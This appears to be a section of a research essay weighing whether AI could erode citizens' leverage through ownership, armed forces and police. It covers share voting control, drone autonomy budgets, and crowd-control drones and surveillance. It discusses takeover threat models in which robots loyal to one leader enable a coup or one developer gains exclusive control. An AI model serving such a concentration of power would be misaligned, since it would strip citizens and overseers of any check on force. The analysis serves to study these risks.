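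Some companies also give their founders extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 13 that carry ten votes each. The other 87 shares carry one vote each, so the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar arrangement. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes, and one class of shares has none. In Finviz's figures, nonvoting shares made up 2.94 percentage points of Alphabet's 6.10% weight in the S&P 500. Almost half the money an index investor puts into Alphabet therefore buys shares that even the fund manager can't vote.

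Outside investors have even less formal control over OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI developers. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its for-profit company, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its directors. Both arrangements are meant to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. Listing either company on the stock market would let the public buy a share of its profits but would not necessarily change who chooses its board.

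Formal control has limits, however. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees won because the company could not function without them. If AI took over most of OpenAI's research, the same threat would be much weaker, and those with formal control would have less reason to compromise.

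Ordinary shareholders have no comparable threat. When a saver sells Nvidia shares, another investor buys them, and Nvidia loses no money. Investors have leverage mainly when a company needs new capital. Firmus, an Australian data-center operator, dropped a planned $5 billion share sale in October 2026 because demand was weak, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From boon to burden*. But institutions and rich households own most of the capital such companies need, so this leverage does little for everyone else.

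### Lasting power, a bubble or a public stake?

Today's largest companies may not end up controlling the AI economy, because market leaders often lose their positions. Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* reports that the three largest companies in the mid-1980s were IBM, AT&T and Exxon, which together made up 13.4% of the S&P 500. None of them is in today's top three. Still, the six large US firms have kept about the same weight for two years, through several scares, so investors may have correctly identified the companies that will control the AI economy.

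Even if a few firms dominate the stock market for a long time, citizens may still be able to constrain them. Railroads dominated the American stock market when Congress gave regulators the power to cap their rates in 1906. But the railroads needed workers and customers, and it is less clear what a highly automated AI company would need from the public.

Others think the market is in a bubble. The twenty largest companies made up 50.8% of the S&P 500's value in October 2025 but a much smaller share of its earnings, according to Benzinga's *These 20 Stocks Now Make Up Half Of The S&P 500* (2025). Their prices therefore depended heavily on expected future profits.

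South Korea's stock market has already lost much of its gain. Jun (2026) reports in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom* that the KOSPI more than doubled in 2026 before closing at 9,114.55 on June 22. By November 25 it had fallen by 48%. Borrowed money made the fall worse, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix account for more than one-fourth*. Loans for buying shares in the two chipmakers rose from an average of 6.7% of all stock-purchase loans in 2025 to 33.6% in August 2026.

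In October Samsung became the first technology company to announce a quarterly operating profit above 100 trillion won, but its shares fell by 2.4%. Investors had started to worry about profits in later years. Goldman Sachs expects prices for the main kinds of memory chip to fall by about 20% in 2028 as supply catches up with demand. The worry looks more like a response to an ordinary chip cycle than a judgment about whether AI works.

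The KOSPI fell by more than 6% on November 6, after the US midterm elections. The Korea Times' *US midterms impact Korean indexes* (2026) attributes part of the selling to fears that Democrats would regulate AI and restrict data centers. Investors evidently thought American voters could still cost AI companies a lot of money, which is modest evidence for continuity.

The stock market may give the public a broad stake in AI, but the poorer half of US households own too little stock for even a doubling of share prices to replace a lost wage. Stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But the poorer half owned only about $370 billion of stock outside workplace plans in mid-2026, or about $5,400 per household. If share prices doubled, the average household in that half would gain roughly six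 weeks' pay from a $47,000 job.

Governments could give more people a share of the gains. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a 2025 US law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. The accounts are a useful precedent, though $1,000 is a small stake in an automated economy.

### What would a crash show?

A crash would show that investors had paid too much for future profits, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether AI can do people's jobs. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value after the dot-com boom, while online shopping kept growing.

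The crash could come from price competition that also encourages employers to keep replacing workers. Suppose an AI company charges $30,000 a year for a service that does the work of an employee paid $60,000, until competitors copy it and drive the price down to $3,000. The company loses 90% of its revenue from each customer and its shares collapse, but employers have an even stronger reason to replace the worker. This outcome would support the gradual displacement narrative and count against the rentier-state narrative, because the government would have no large AI profits to rely on for revenue.

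A crash and the layoffs after it would barely help distinguish gradual displacement from continuity, because a crash would probably cause a recession, and firms lay people off in recessions anyway. To use invented numbers, a crash by 2030 might have a 50% chance under gradual displacement and 60% under continuity. A crash followed by two years of economic growth in which hiring in AI-exposed jobs kept falling might have a 20% chance under gradual displacement and 4% under continuity, making it five times as likely under gradual displacement. If hiring recovered along with the economy, that would be evidence for continuity.

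Share prices are weak evidence about the automated-force narrative, since armies can keep buying robots when stocks fall. A crash could make the exclusive-access narrative more likely if it bankrupted smaller developers and left one or two rich companies with the strongest models. It could also make that narrative less likely by cutting off the money a leading company needs to stay ahead.

If AI stocks crashed, stock ownership would probably look more equal for a while, which could be misleading. The top 1%'s share of household stock fell from 45.5% at the end of 1999 to 39.3% in the third quarter of 2001, but poorer families had not gained control of anything, and by 2007 the top 1%'s share had risen to 49.4%.

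### Ownership readings for 2030

Most families buy stock out of their wages, so under the rentier-state narrative their share of the market should fall after they lose work and have to sell stock or stop saving. There is little sign of this yet. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of participants in 401(k) plans run by Fidelity kept or raised their contribution rates, according to UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*. That figure could miss people who have lost their jobs and no longer contribute.

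| Reading | Latest | Favors a loss of leverage | Favors continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of household stock owned by the bottom 90% | About 12.7% (early 2026) | Below 9%, after a fall in wages (rentier state) | 11% or more |
| Saving in workplace retirement plans | Contribution rates steady | Falls for years while the economy and AI profits grow (rentier state or gradual displacement) | Falls only in recessions |
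| Public funds' stakes in AI companies | Large in Norway and South Korea | Officials control both the votes and the payouts (rentier state) | Citizens have a legal claim on the income |
| Power to replace the head of a frontier developer | Varies between boards, founders and trusts | Passes to one person or a small group of insiders (exclusive access) | Outsiders can use it, and have done so |

The 9% threshold is below the level the old trend would reach by 2030. The share owned by households between the 50th and 90th percentiles fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2019, and at that pace the bottom 90% would still own about 10% in 2030. The threshold may need to change once the Fed adds its 2025 survey. The survey takes place every three years, so the 2028 edition is likely to be the only other direct measurement before 2030.

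## Are armed forces buying machines that replace soldiers?

Armed forces are buying drones in huge numbers, but almost all of them still need people to launch, steer and repair them. Ukraine has gone further than any other country in fighting with drones, yet is still severely short of soldiers. The Pentagon wants to spend several times as much on drones as before, but Congress has not approved the money and has recently authorized more troops. So far there is little sign that either government could use force without its soldiers' consent.

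### What does the human still do?

The US military's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The table gives examples of how much different systems leave to people.

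| Type | What the human does | Example | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Steers the machine and chooses each target | MQ-9 Reaper aircraft | The crew, before every shot |
| Semi-autonomous | Chooses the target and lets the machine finish the attack | Small drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot has marked | The pilot, before every attack |
| Supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | Patriot air-defense missiles in automatic mode | The operator, if there is time |
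| Fully autonomous | Switches the machine on | Israel's Harpy, which searches an area for radars and dives into them | Whoever launches it |

The Harpy, a fully autonomous weapon that attacks radars, dates from around 1990. A machine can easily recognize a radar by the signal it gives off, but a rebel in a crowd looks much like everyone else. A software update can also move a drone from one row of the table to another, so the number of drones is a poor guide to how many people could refuse to use them.

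### Why spending totals mislead

The US Air Force estimated around 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including pilots working in shifts, maintenance crews and analysts who watched the video. The larger Global Hawk needed 300. Buying more of these aircraft made the government depend on more people, although fewer of them were in danger.

Small attack drones need far fewer people each, and software can reduce the number further. Suppose an army uses 1,000 drones, each with its own pilot, and employs one technician for every two drones, for a total of 1,500 people. If better software lets one pilot supervise 20 drones, the army needs only 50 pilots and 500 technicians. The number of pilots who could refuse to attack falls by 95%, even though the army owns the same drones and may have spent very little on the software.

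The number of people needed per machine, including technicians, is the best measure of how little a government depends on people to enforce its orders. It is also the hardest to get, because armies prefer to publicize tests in which one soldier controls many drones. Troop numbers are easier to find, but they need to be compared with how many soldiers the army wanted and could recruit. The ratio of autonomy spending to personnel spending is the easiest to find but the least informative. Rules on who must authorize force also matter, and so does who can change them.

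### What the Pentagon asked for and what it got

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own section of the budget. For 2027, it requested up to $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. DefenseScoop (2026) calculated the increase at more than 24,000%.

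That percentage is misleading because the office's job changed. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the new request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. That is about four times the $13.4 billion requested for 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, $14.4 billion of the $53.6 billion would pay for defenses against drones. Without that money, the request is about three times the 2026 figure. $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, and only $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", which helps machines work together.

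Congress has not approved this increase. The Pentagon put the $53.6 billion in a reconciliation request, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Republicans used the same process to add roughly $150 billion for defense in the 2026 budget cycle. But Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that by early December the reconciliation effort appeared to have reached a dead end.

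The regular budget is also unfinished. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The same bill provides $202.9 billion for pay and benefits. The Pentagon's full $53.6 billion would equal 26% of that personnel budget, while the committee's $6.2 billion equals 3%. The bill is only a committee proposal, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026).

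Much less money has gone into an actual purchasing program. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched Drone Dominance, a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army expected deliveries to rise from tens of thousands in 2026 to hundreds of thousands by 2027. A delivered drone is useful only once a unit has learned to fly it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that if the reconciliation money doesn't come, the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones. Those drones would replace other weapons, so the Pentagon might still need just as many soldiers.

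The US military's personnel plans suggest that it expects to need people. Congress authorized about 1.3 million active-duty troops for fiscal 2026, some 26,000 more than the year before. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in initial operation by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo requiring officials to give the services directions on robotics career fields by December 4. The military would have little reason to plan careers in robotics if it expected to do without soldiers soon.

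The Army plans to go beyond small drones. Its October guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and artillery by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The number of people needed to supervise these vehicles will be a better sign of whether they replace soldiers than the number of vehicles fielded.

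### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has the strongest motive to replace soldiers with machines, and has several years of practice doing so. It made about two million drones in 2024 and planned to more than double that in 2025. By many estimates, drones now cause most casualties on both sides. But a typical attack-drone team still has two to four people, including a pilot and someone to prepare the explosives.

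Ukraine has one of the world's largest drone fleets, but it still needs every soldier it can persuade to stay, so soldiers can do great damage by leaving. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defense minister in January 2026, he told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million people were wanted for avoiding mobilization.

Drone autonomy is spreading in Ukraine mainly because of radio jamming. If a drone loses contact with its pilot in the last few hundred meters, software can keep it on course to its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army with that guidance would need fewer drones and pilots for the same result, but a person still chooses what to attack.

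Ground robots come closer to replacing infantry. One Ukrainian unit reported that a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. The robot spared several soldiers a very dangerous job, but it still depended on operators, who controlled it from a distance and serviced it about every two days. More ambitious plans are at an early stage. A former Ukrainian defense minister recently launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

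The evidence from China is much thinner because its government doesn't publish its spending on autonomous weapons. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed armed robot "wolves", large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft. In January 2026, state television showed a test in which one soldier reportedly controlled more than 200 drones. If that worked in combat, it would be a large step toward enforcer independence. But a televised test doesn't show how many people prepared the drones or what happens when an enemy jams them. China still has about two million people in its armed forces.

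Xi Jinping may also have a political reason to want machines in place of soldiers. In January 2026 his government placed Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, under investigation, after several years of military purges. A ruler with so little trust in his officers might like weapons that don't need their cooperation. No public evidence so far shows that China has bought them for that purpose.

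### Machines loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about what happens once a robot can fully replace a soldier. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says American troops are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to stay in power illegally could not count on them. He notes that Donald Trump met resistance when he sought military help against protests. Robots would have only the loyalties somebody gave them, and Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow the president's instructions.

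Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command makes the second recommendation more urgent because it would put scattered drone programs under one four-star commander. But the Senate would have to confirm that commander, and the National Law Review expects the individual services to keep doing most of the purchasing.

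The most practical objection is that robots break down, so a robot army might stop working within days or weeks if its technicians walked out. A ruler might need only a few days to seize power, though, and he could keep the technicians loyal with money or fear. Keeping power for years is harder. Forethought answers that sufficiently advanced AI could do the physical work too. But if robots could repair other robots, they could also do the work of many mechanics and electricians, so civilian jobs would probably be disappearing at about the same time. The scenario in which soldiers become unnecessary well before other workers therefore requires either a quick coup or technicians who stay loyal.

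Supply chains are another weakness. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. Any government that relies on foreign parts gives the supplier leverage over it. This does little for citizens, because a foreign government could use that leverage for its own ends or help the ruler in exchange for something it wants.

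Rival forces can also stop a coup. The US Army, Navy and Air Force have separate commanders, and state governors normally control the National Guard. If each force had its own machines, a disloyal commander would have to consider what the others would do. But in Davidson's earlier example, a small disloyal force could win if all the other systems did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Rival machines would protect citizens only if somebody had the authority and enough time to use them.

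The weapons now used in Ukraine are much better suited to defeating a rival army unit than to governing a city. A drone that can destroy a tank can't search a house, make an arrest or tell a striking worker from a shopper. A ruler who killed large numbers of his own people would also destroy part of the economy he wanted to control. Machines might still frighten people into obeying, and whether they could control a crowd without willing police officers is a separate question. But the ability to defeat army units would be useful in a coup, because plotters first have to deter soldiers who might resist.

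### Who must authorize an attack?

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has lacked a clear definition of that phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

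Instead, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it meets one of several exemptions. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo this review, according to another Breaking Defense (2023) article. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had waived it. The deputy secretary can waive most of the requirements. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

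In mid-2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

A defense bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would write parts of the 2023 directive into law, so the Pentagon could not change them on its own. It would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected their targets. It would also forbid AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test these systems, the Arms Control Association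 reports.

Senate Democrats blocked the whole defense bill in July because of the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The rules may have a better chance of passing in 2027, since Jack Reed, one of the senators who wrote most of them, is in line to chair the committee. But the administration has said it does not believe Congress has the authority to limit its power, so it might not follow the rules even if they become law.

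Even a strict requirement for human judgment, which is meant to prevent machines from killing the wrong people by mistake, would not be enough to protect citizens against a coup. A president who personally approved every attack would arguably satisfy it without needing anyone else's consent. Protection against a coup would require several people to agree, including some the president could not easily replace.

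### When AI companies refuse

People who build the software can also refuse to help. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

In a more direct dispute, Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. By October an appeals court had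 upheld the Pentagon's decision, according to another C4ISRNET headline.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under its published terms, its models will not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute shows that one developer can refuse, with serious consequences for itself, and that the government can quickly find another. This is modest evidence for the automated-force narrative. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder for the Pentagon to get around, though it could still try open-weight models or build its own.

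### What would favor automated force by 2030?

The best evidence would be an army that replaced its combat troops while civilian employers still needed workers. Under gradual displacement, soldiers should lose their jobs at about the same time as civilians or later, and armies should find recruits easily because civilian jobs are scarce.

| Reading by 2030 | Favors automated force | Favors gradual displacement |
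|---|---|---|
| Combat troops | Cut sharply while unemployment is low | Cut along with, or after, civilian jobs |
| Recruitment | The army turns away suitable applicants even though other jobs are plentiful | Applications rise because other jobs are scarce |
| People needed per armed machine, including technicians | Falls much faster than in civilian robotics | Falls at a similar rate in both |
| Authority to attack | One leader can order an attack that nobody else can stop | Several people still approve attacks, but usually accept what the software recommends |
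| Control of armed machines | Moves to one command or a presidential guard | Stays with several services |

South Korea's armed forces shrank by about 20% in six years, to around 450,000 in 2025, while unemployment was low. The main cause is that decades of low birth rates have left too few young men to draft. The military is also investing in drones and robots, so without information on recruitment, the fall in troop numbers could be mistaken for automation. The decline would be more worrying if the country had plenty of potential soldiers and the military didn't want them.

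Suppose, using invented numbers, that under automated force there is a 15% chance that a major military will cut its combat troops by a quarter by 2030, while unemployment is low and there is no shortage of recruits. Suppose the chance is 2% under gradual displacement and 3% under continuity. Such a cut would then favor automated force over gradual displacement by 7.5 to 1, and over continuity by 5 to 1. If no such cut happened, that would favor each of the other two narratives over automated force by only about 1.15 to 1, because even under automated force most armies will probably still need their soldiers in 2030.

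## Could police control crowds without willing officers?

No police force can yet control crowds without willing officers. Software now does much of the work of identifying protesters and watching crowds, and police in India and Albania dropped tear gas from drones in 2026. But officers still had to hold the streets and make the arrests. A ruler whose forces stop obeying can still lose power within days, as Madagascar's president did in October 2025.

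Repression takes many people because crowds are large and arrests are slow. If two officers need two hours to arrest, search and book one protester, a force of 200 officers can make 400 arrests in an eight-hour shift, less than 1% of a crowd of 50,000. The others will go home only if they fear what the officers might do next, so the government has little left to frighten them with once the officers make it clear that they won't act.

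### What happens when security forces refuse?

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or break away from a country. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped obeying orders on a large scale. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in their test, a defection multiplied the odds of full success, relative to failure, by about 46, but defections had no clear benefit for violent campaigns.

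The 46-fold difference is in the odds of success, not in the probability. If a campaign without defections had a 33% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 2, multiplying those odds by 46 would give 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96%, which is roughly three times as high. The estimate is also shaky because it rests on few campaigns. Among 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the multiplier was only about 4.

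Soldiers also have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing. The data treat each campaign as a single observation, so they can't show whether the defection or the collapse came first. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large defection.

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, looked only at crises in which police had failed to contain mostly peaceful protests and a dictator needed the army, and found 40 between 1946 and 2014. In 15 of them the army stayed in its barracks or sided with the protesters, and 13 of those rulers were gone within a year. In another 19 the army attacked the protesters, yet 12 of the rulers still fell. In the other six the army staged a coup. The army's choice made more difference to whether democracy followed. Countries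 became democracies within three years in 12 of the 15 cases where the army stayed out or sided with the protesters, but in only 5 of the 19 where it attacked.

Even perfectly obedient machines would not guarantee that a dictator stays in power. Poland's army crushed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, but the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, was still forced out by his Politburo colleagues.

Most refusals are less dramatic than a mutiny. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) call the existing evidence on defection "limited and mixed", partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common when the campaign is violent. A person can easily shirk by arriving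 late, aiming high or failing to find an address. A machine would do so only if somebody programmed or ordered it to, so automation would threaten shirking before it threatened open mutiny.

Rulers can also reduce defection without machines. One old method is to split the security forces into specialized bodies. In research summarized by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% when the forces were minimally divided and 14% when they were moderately divided. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection under rulers who had used a broad set of protections against coups, perhaps because those rulers had more reason to distrust their forces. A fall in defections by 2030 would not by itself show that machines had replaced anyone.

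### Madagascar, October 2025

Young people in Madagascar began protesting power and water shortages on September 25. Police responded harshly, and the UN human rights office counted at least 22 deaths in the first days, a figure the government disputed. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protesters started to demand his resignation too.

On October 11, police in Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo, again used stun grenades and tear gas. Then soldiers from a unit called CAPSAT drove into the city to join the demonstrators, and the police left, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. One of the unit's officers, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had told other troops, "do not accept orders from your superiors to shoot at your friends." Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) reports that he also asked them to stop planes from leaving the country. The CAPSAT soldiers escorted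 the marchers to May 13 Square, a traditional site of protest.

DW reported that by Sunday the unit had claimed command of all the armed forces and picked a new army chief, whom the minister for the armed forces accepted. There was some resistance, and a Reuters witness saw three people injured after shots on the road to the unit's barracks, according to Daily Sabah's *Madagascar leader accuses elite military unit of attempted coup* (2025). Reports emerged on Monday that Rajoelina had fled. Parliament voted to remove him on Tuesday. Randrianirina announced that the army was taking power, and he became president by the end of the week.

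CAPSAT consists of administrative and technical officers, whose ordinary work is closer to payroll and supply than to combat. A robot army would still need technicians, and they could refuse orders as CAPSAT did. Tear gas drones might have helped the police against the students that Saturday, but they would have been little use against soldiers in army vehicles.

When soldiers refuse orders, citizens gain leverage, but they share it with the soldiers. Madagascar's protesters got rid of President Rajoelina but did not choose his replacement. CAPSAT had also helped bring him to power in 2009, so its officers had experience changing governments and may have had ambitions of their own.

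### Which parts of crowd control can machines do?

| Task | What machines did in 2025 and 2026 | What still needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding organizers | Sorted posts, messages and phone locations | Questioning suspects and checking leads |
| Watching crowds | Filmed from above and matched faces to lists | Flying or supervising drones, and repairing them |
| Deciding whom to stop | Flagged possible matches | Confirming the match and making the stop |
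| Using force | Carried and dropped tear gas | Flying the drone, choosing the target and holding the ground |
| Arresting and detaining | Very little | Seizing, transporting and guarding people |

Finding organizers used to take a large staff. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Language models can now read far more messages than such a staff could. In February 2025 OpenAI banned users who had asked its models for help with a tool for monitoring protests abroad, apparently for Chinese security services. Finding organizers may be the task where AI saves the most labor, although AI is less useful against a movement whose members hardly know one another and have no leader to arrest.

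Machines also do most of the work of watching crowds, but surveillance alone doesn't disperse them. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, US border officials flew Predator drones over the city, but the federal government still sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines. American police increasingly send drones to emergency calls ahead of patrol cars. This can save officers a wasted trip, but someone still has to go if the caller needs help.

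Police generally treat software as an adviser when deciding whom to stop. London's Metropolitan Police made more than 900 arrests with the help of live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Cameras compared passing faces with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to approach. Chinese officials went further in June 2022, when they turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red to keep bank customers from protesting in Zhengzhou. A red code barred its holder from trains and public buildings, so the ordinary staff who checked codes enforced the restriction, probably without knowing its purpose. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

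### Tear gas from the air

Police have begun using remote force against crowds, though this is still rare. Police in Chandigarh, India, used a tear gas drone on August 15, 2026, when marchers tried to break through barricades and some arrived with swords. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that an officer pulled the pin and clamped the grenade under the drone. An operator watching from a safe distance then opened the clamp, and the grenade burst about four seconds later. Police used 100 tear gas grenades that day and threw most of them by hand. Police in Haryana state had used similar drones against farmers in February 2024.

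The drone could lift at least 7 kilograms, and each grenade weighed about 200 grams, so by weight alone it could carry 35. The hardware for gassing a crowd with very few officers is therefore nearly available. Chandigarh's police say they will use the drone only in exceptional cases, when officers risk injury.

In Albania, where protesters want Prime Minister Edi Rama to resign, police dropped tear gas from drones on November 28 and 29, 2026, according to Heute's *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien*. UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) reported that weekend that officials had not yet confirmed the drone use. At the same time, officers in riot gear advanced on the ground with water cannon. More than 70 people were injured. Thousands returned to the streets on the second day despite the tear gas on the first.

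A month earlier, a police drone had crashed during a student protest in Tirana, the Albanian capital. Mesazhi's *Policia përdor dron për të hedhur gaz lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* describes a suspected tear gas drone that lost control. Radio Nacional's *Protestuesit rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, hidhet gaz lotsjellës dhe ujë me piper*, apparently covering the same incident, reports that protesters brought down a drone monitoring them. In both accounts, officers then moved in with tear gas and water.

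An ordinary law may have thinned the crowds more than the drones did. In late October Albania introduced fines of up to 500,000 lek (about $6,100) for violence, looting or hiding one's identity at a protest, and Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that fewer people have turned out since. The ban on hiding one's identity also makes cameras more useful.

Israel has come closer to automating the weapon itself. In 2022 its army mounted remote-controlled guns above a Palestinian refugee camp in the West Bank. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps keep the guns on target, while a soldier decides whether to shoot.

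Distance could make soldiers and police more willing to obey, because an operator who sees a crowd on a screen runs no risk and can't hear anyone beg. A small team is easier to disrupt, since if 20 operators replace 500 officers, a walkout by ten of them halves the force. But a ruler might find 20 loyal people more easily than 500, so on balance, needing fewer operators probably makes a ruler less dependent on enforcers' willingness to obey.

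Ground robots are much further behind. New York's police tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, accompanied by officers, and withdrew it within months. Chinese cities have put robots on patrol alongside officers. Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 by sending in a bomb-disposal robot with explosives, but such robots still can't handcuff people. Officers will therefore probably be needed longest for arrests and detention.

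### Does surveillance reduce the need for officers?

Even if machines never make an arrest, surveillance can help police by letting them arrest protesters later. In the earlier example, 200 officers could arrest only 400 of 50,000 protesters in a day. If cameras identified everyone, the same officers could arrest them all in 125 days by going to their homes, where no crowd would protect them. An officer who would refuse to fire on a crowd might well agree to arrest someone at home. A few hundred such arrests might frighten the rest.

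The most careful evidence comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China. They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. One contract, from Heilongjiang Province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The analysis compared each prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time:

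*AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls*

Beraja and colleagues measured purchases and unrest in standard deviations, a measure of how much each normally varies. When unrest was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next. Police might have been planning to buy the systems anyway, so the researchers also used unrest that they could predict from the weather, such as thunderstorms on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. That raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

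One study found that weather that usually encourages unrest led to less of it in places where police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities. Police agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

This is the best evidence so far that surveillance makes governments less dependent on willing officers. But governments that hire fewer officers still need some, and the desk workers can refuse too. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data also come from a state with plenty of loyal police, so we can't tell from them what cameras would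 achieve if those police stopped cooperating.

Events since then suggest the effect has limits. In November 2022 people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Police used phone records to track down participants afterwards, but the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. At least 100,000 people marched anyway in June, and the police then said they would not penalize participants. Police could have used cameras to identify marchers, but fining them would still have required officials willing to penalize a crowd of that size.

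### Cameras, courts and councils

Cameras can also weaken a government by recording what its forces do. In November 1991 Indonesian troops opened fire on a funeral procession in Dili, East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, a British filmmaker's footage caused outrage abroad and helped turn a local struggle into an international one. East Timor voted for independence in 1999. Today almost everyone in a crowd has a camera, and a drone's footage can be evidence against its operators. Albania's ombudsman has demanded the police video and radio recordings from the November protests and is due to report to parliament in December.

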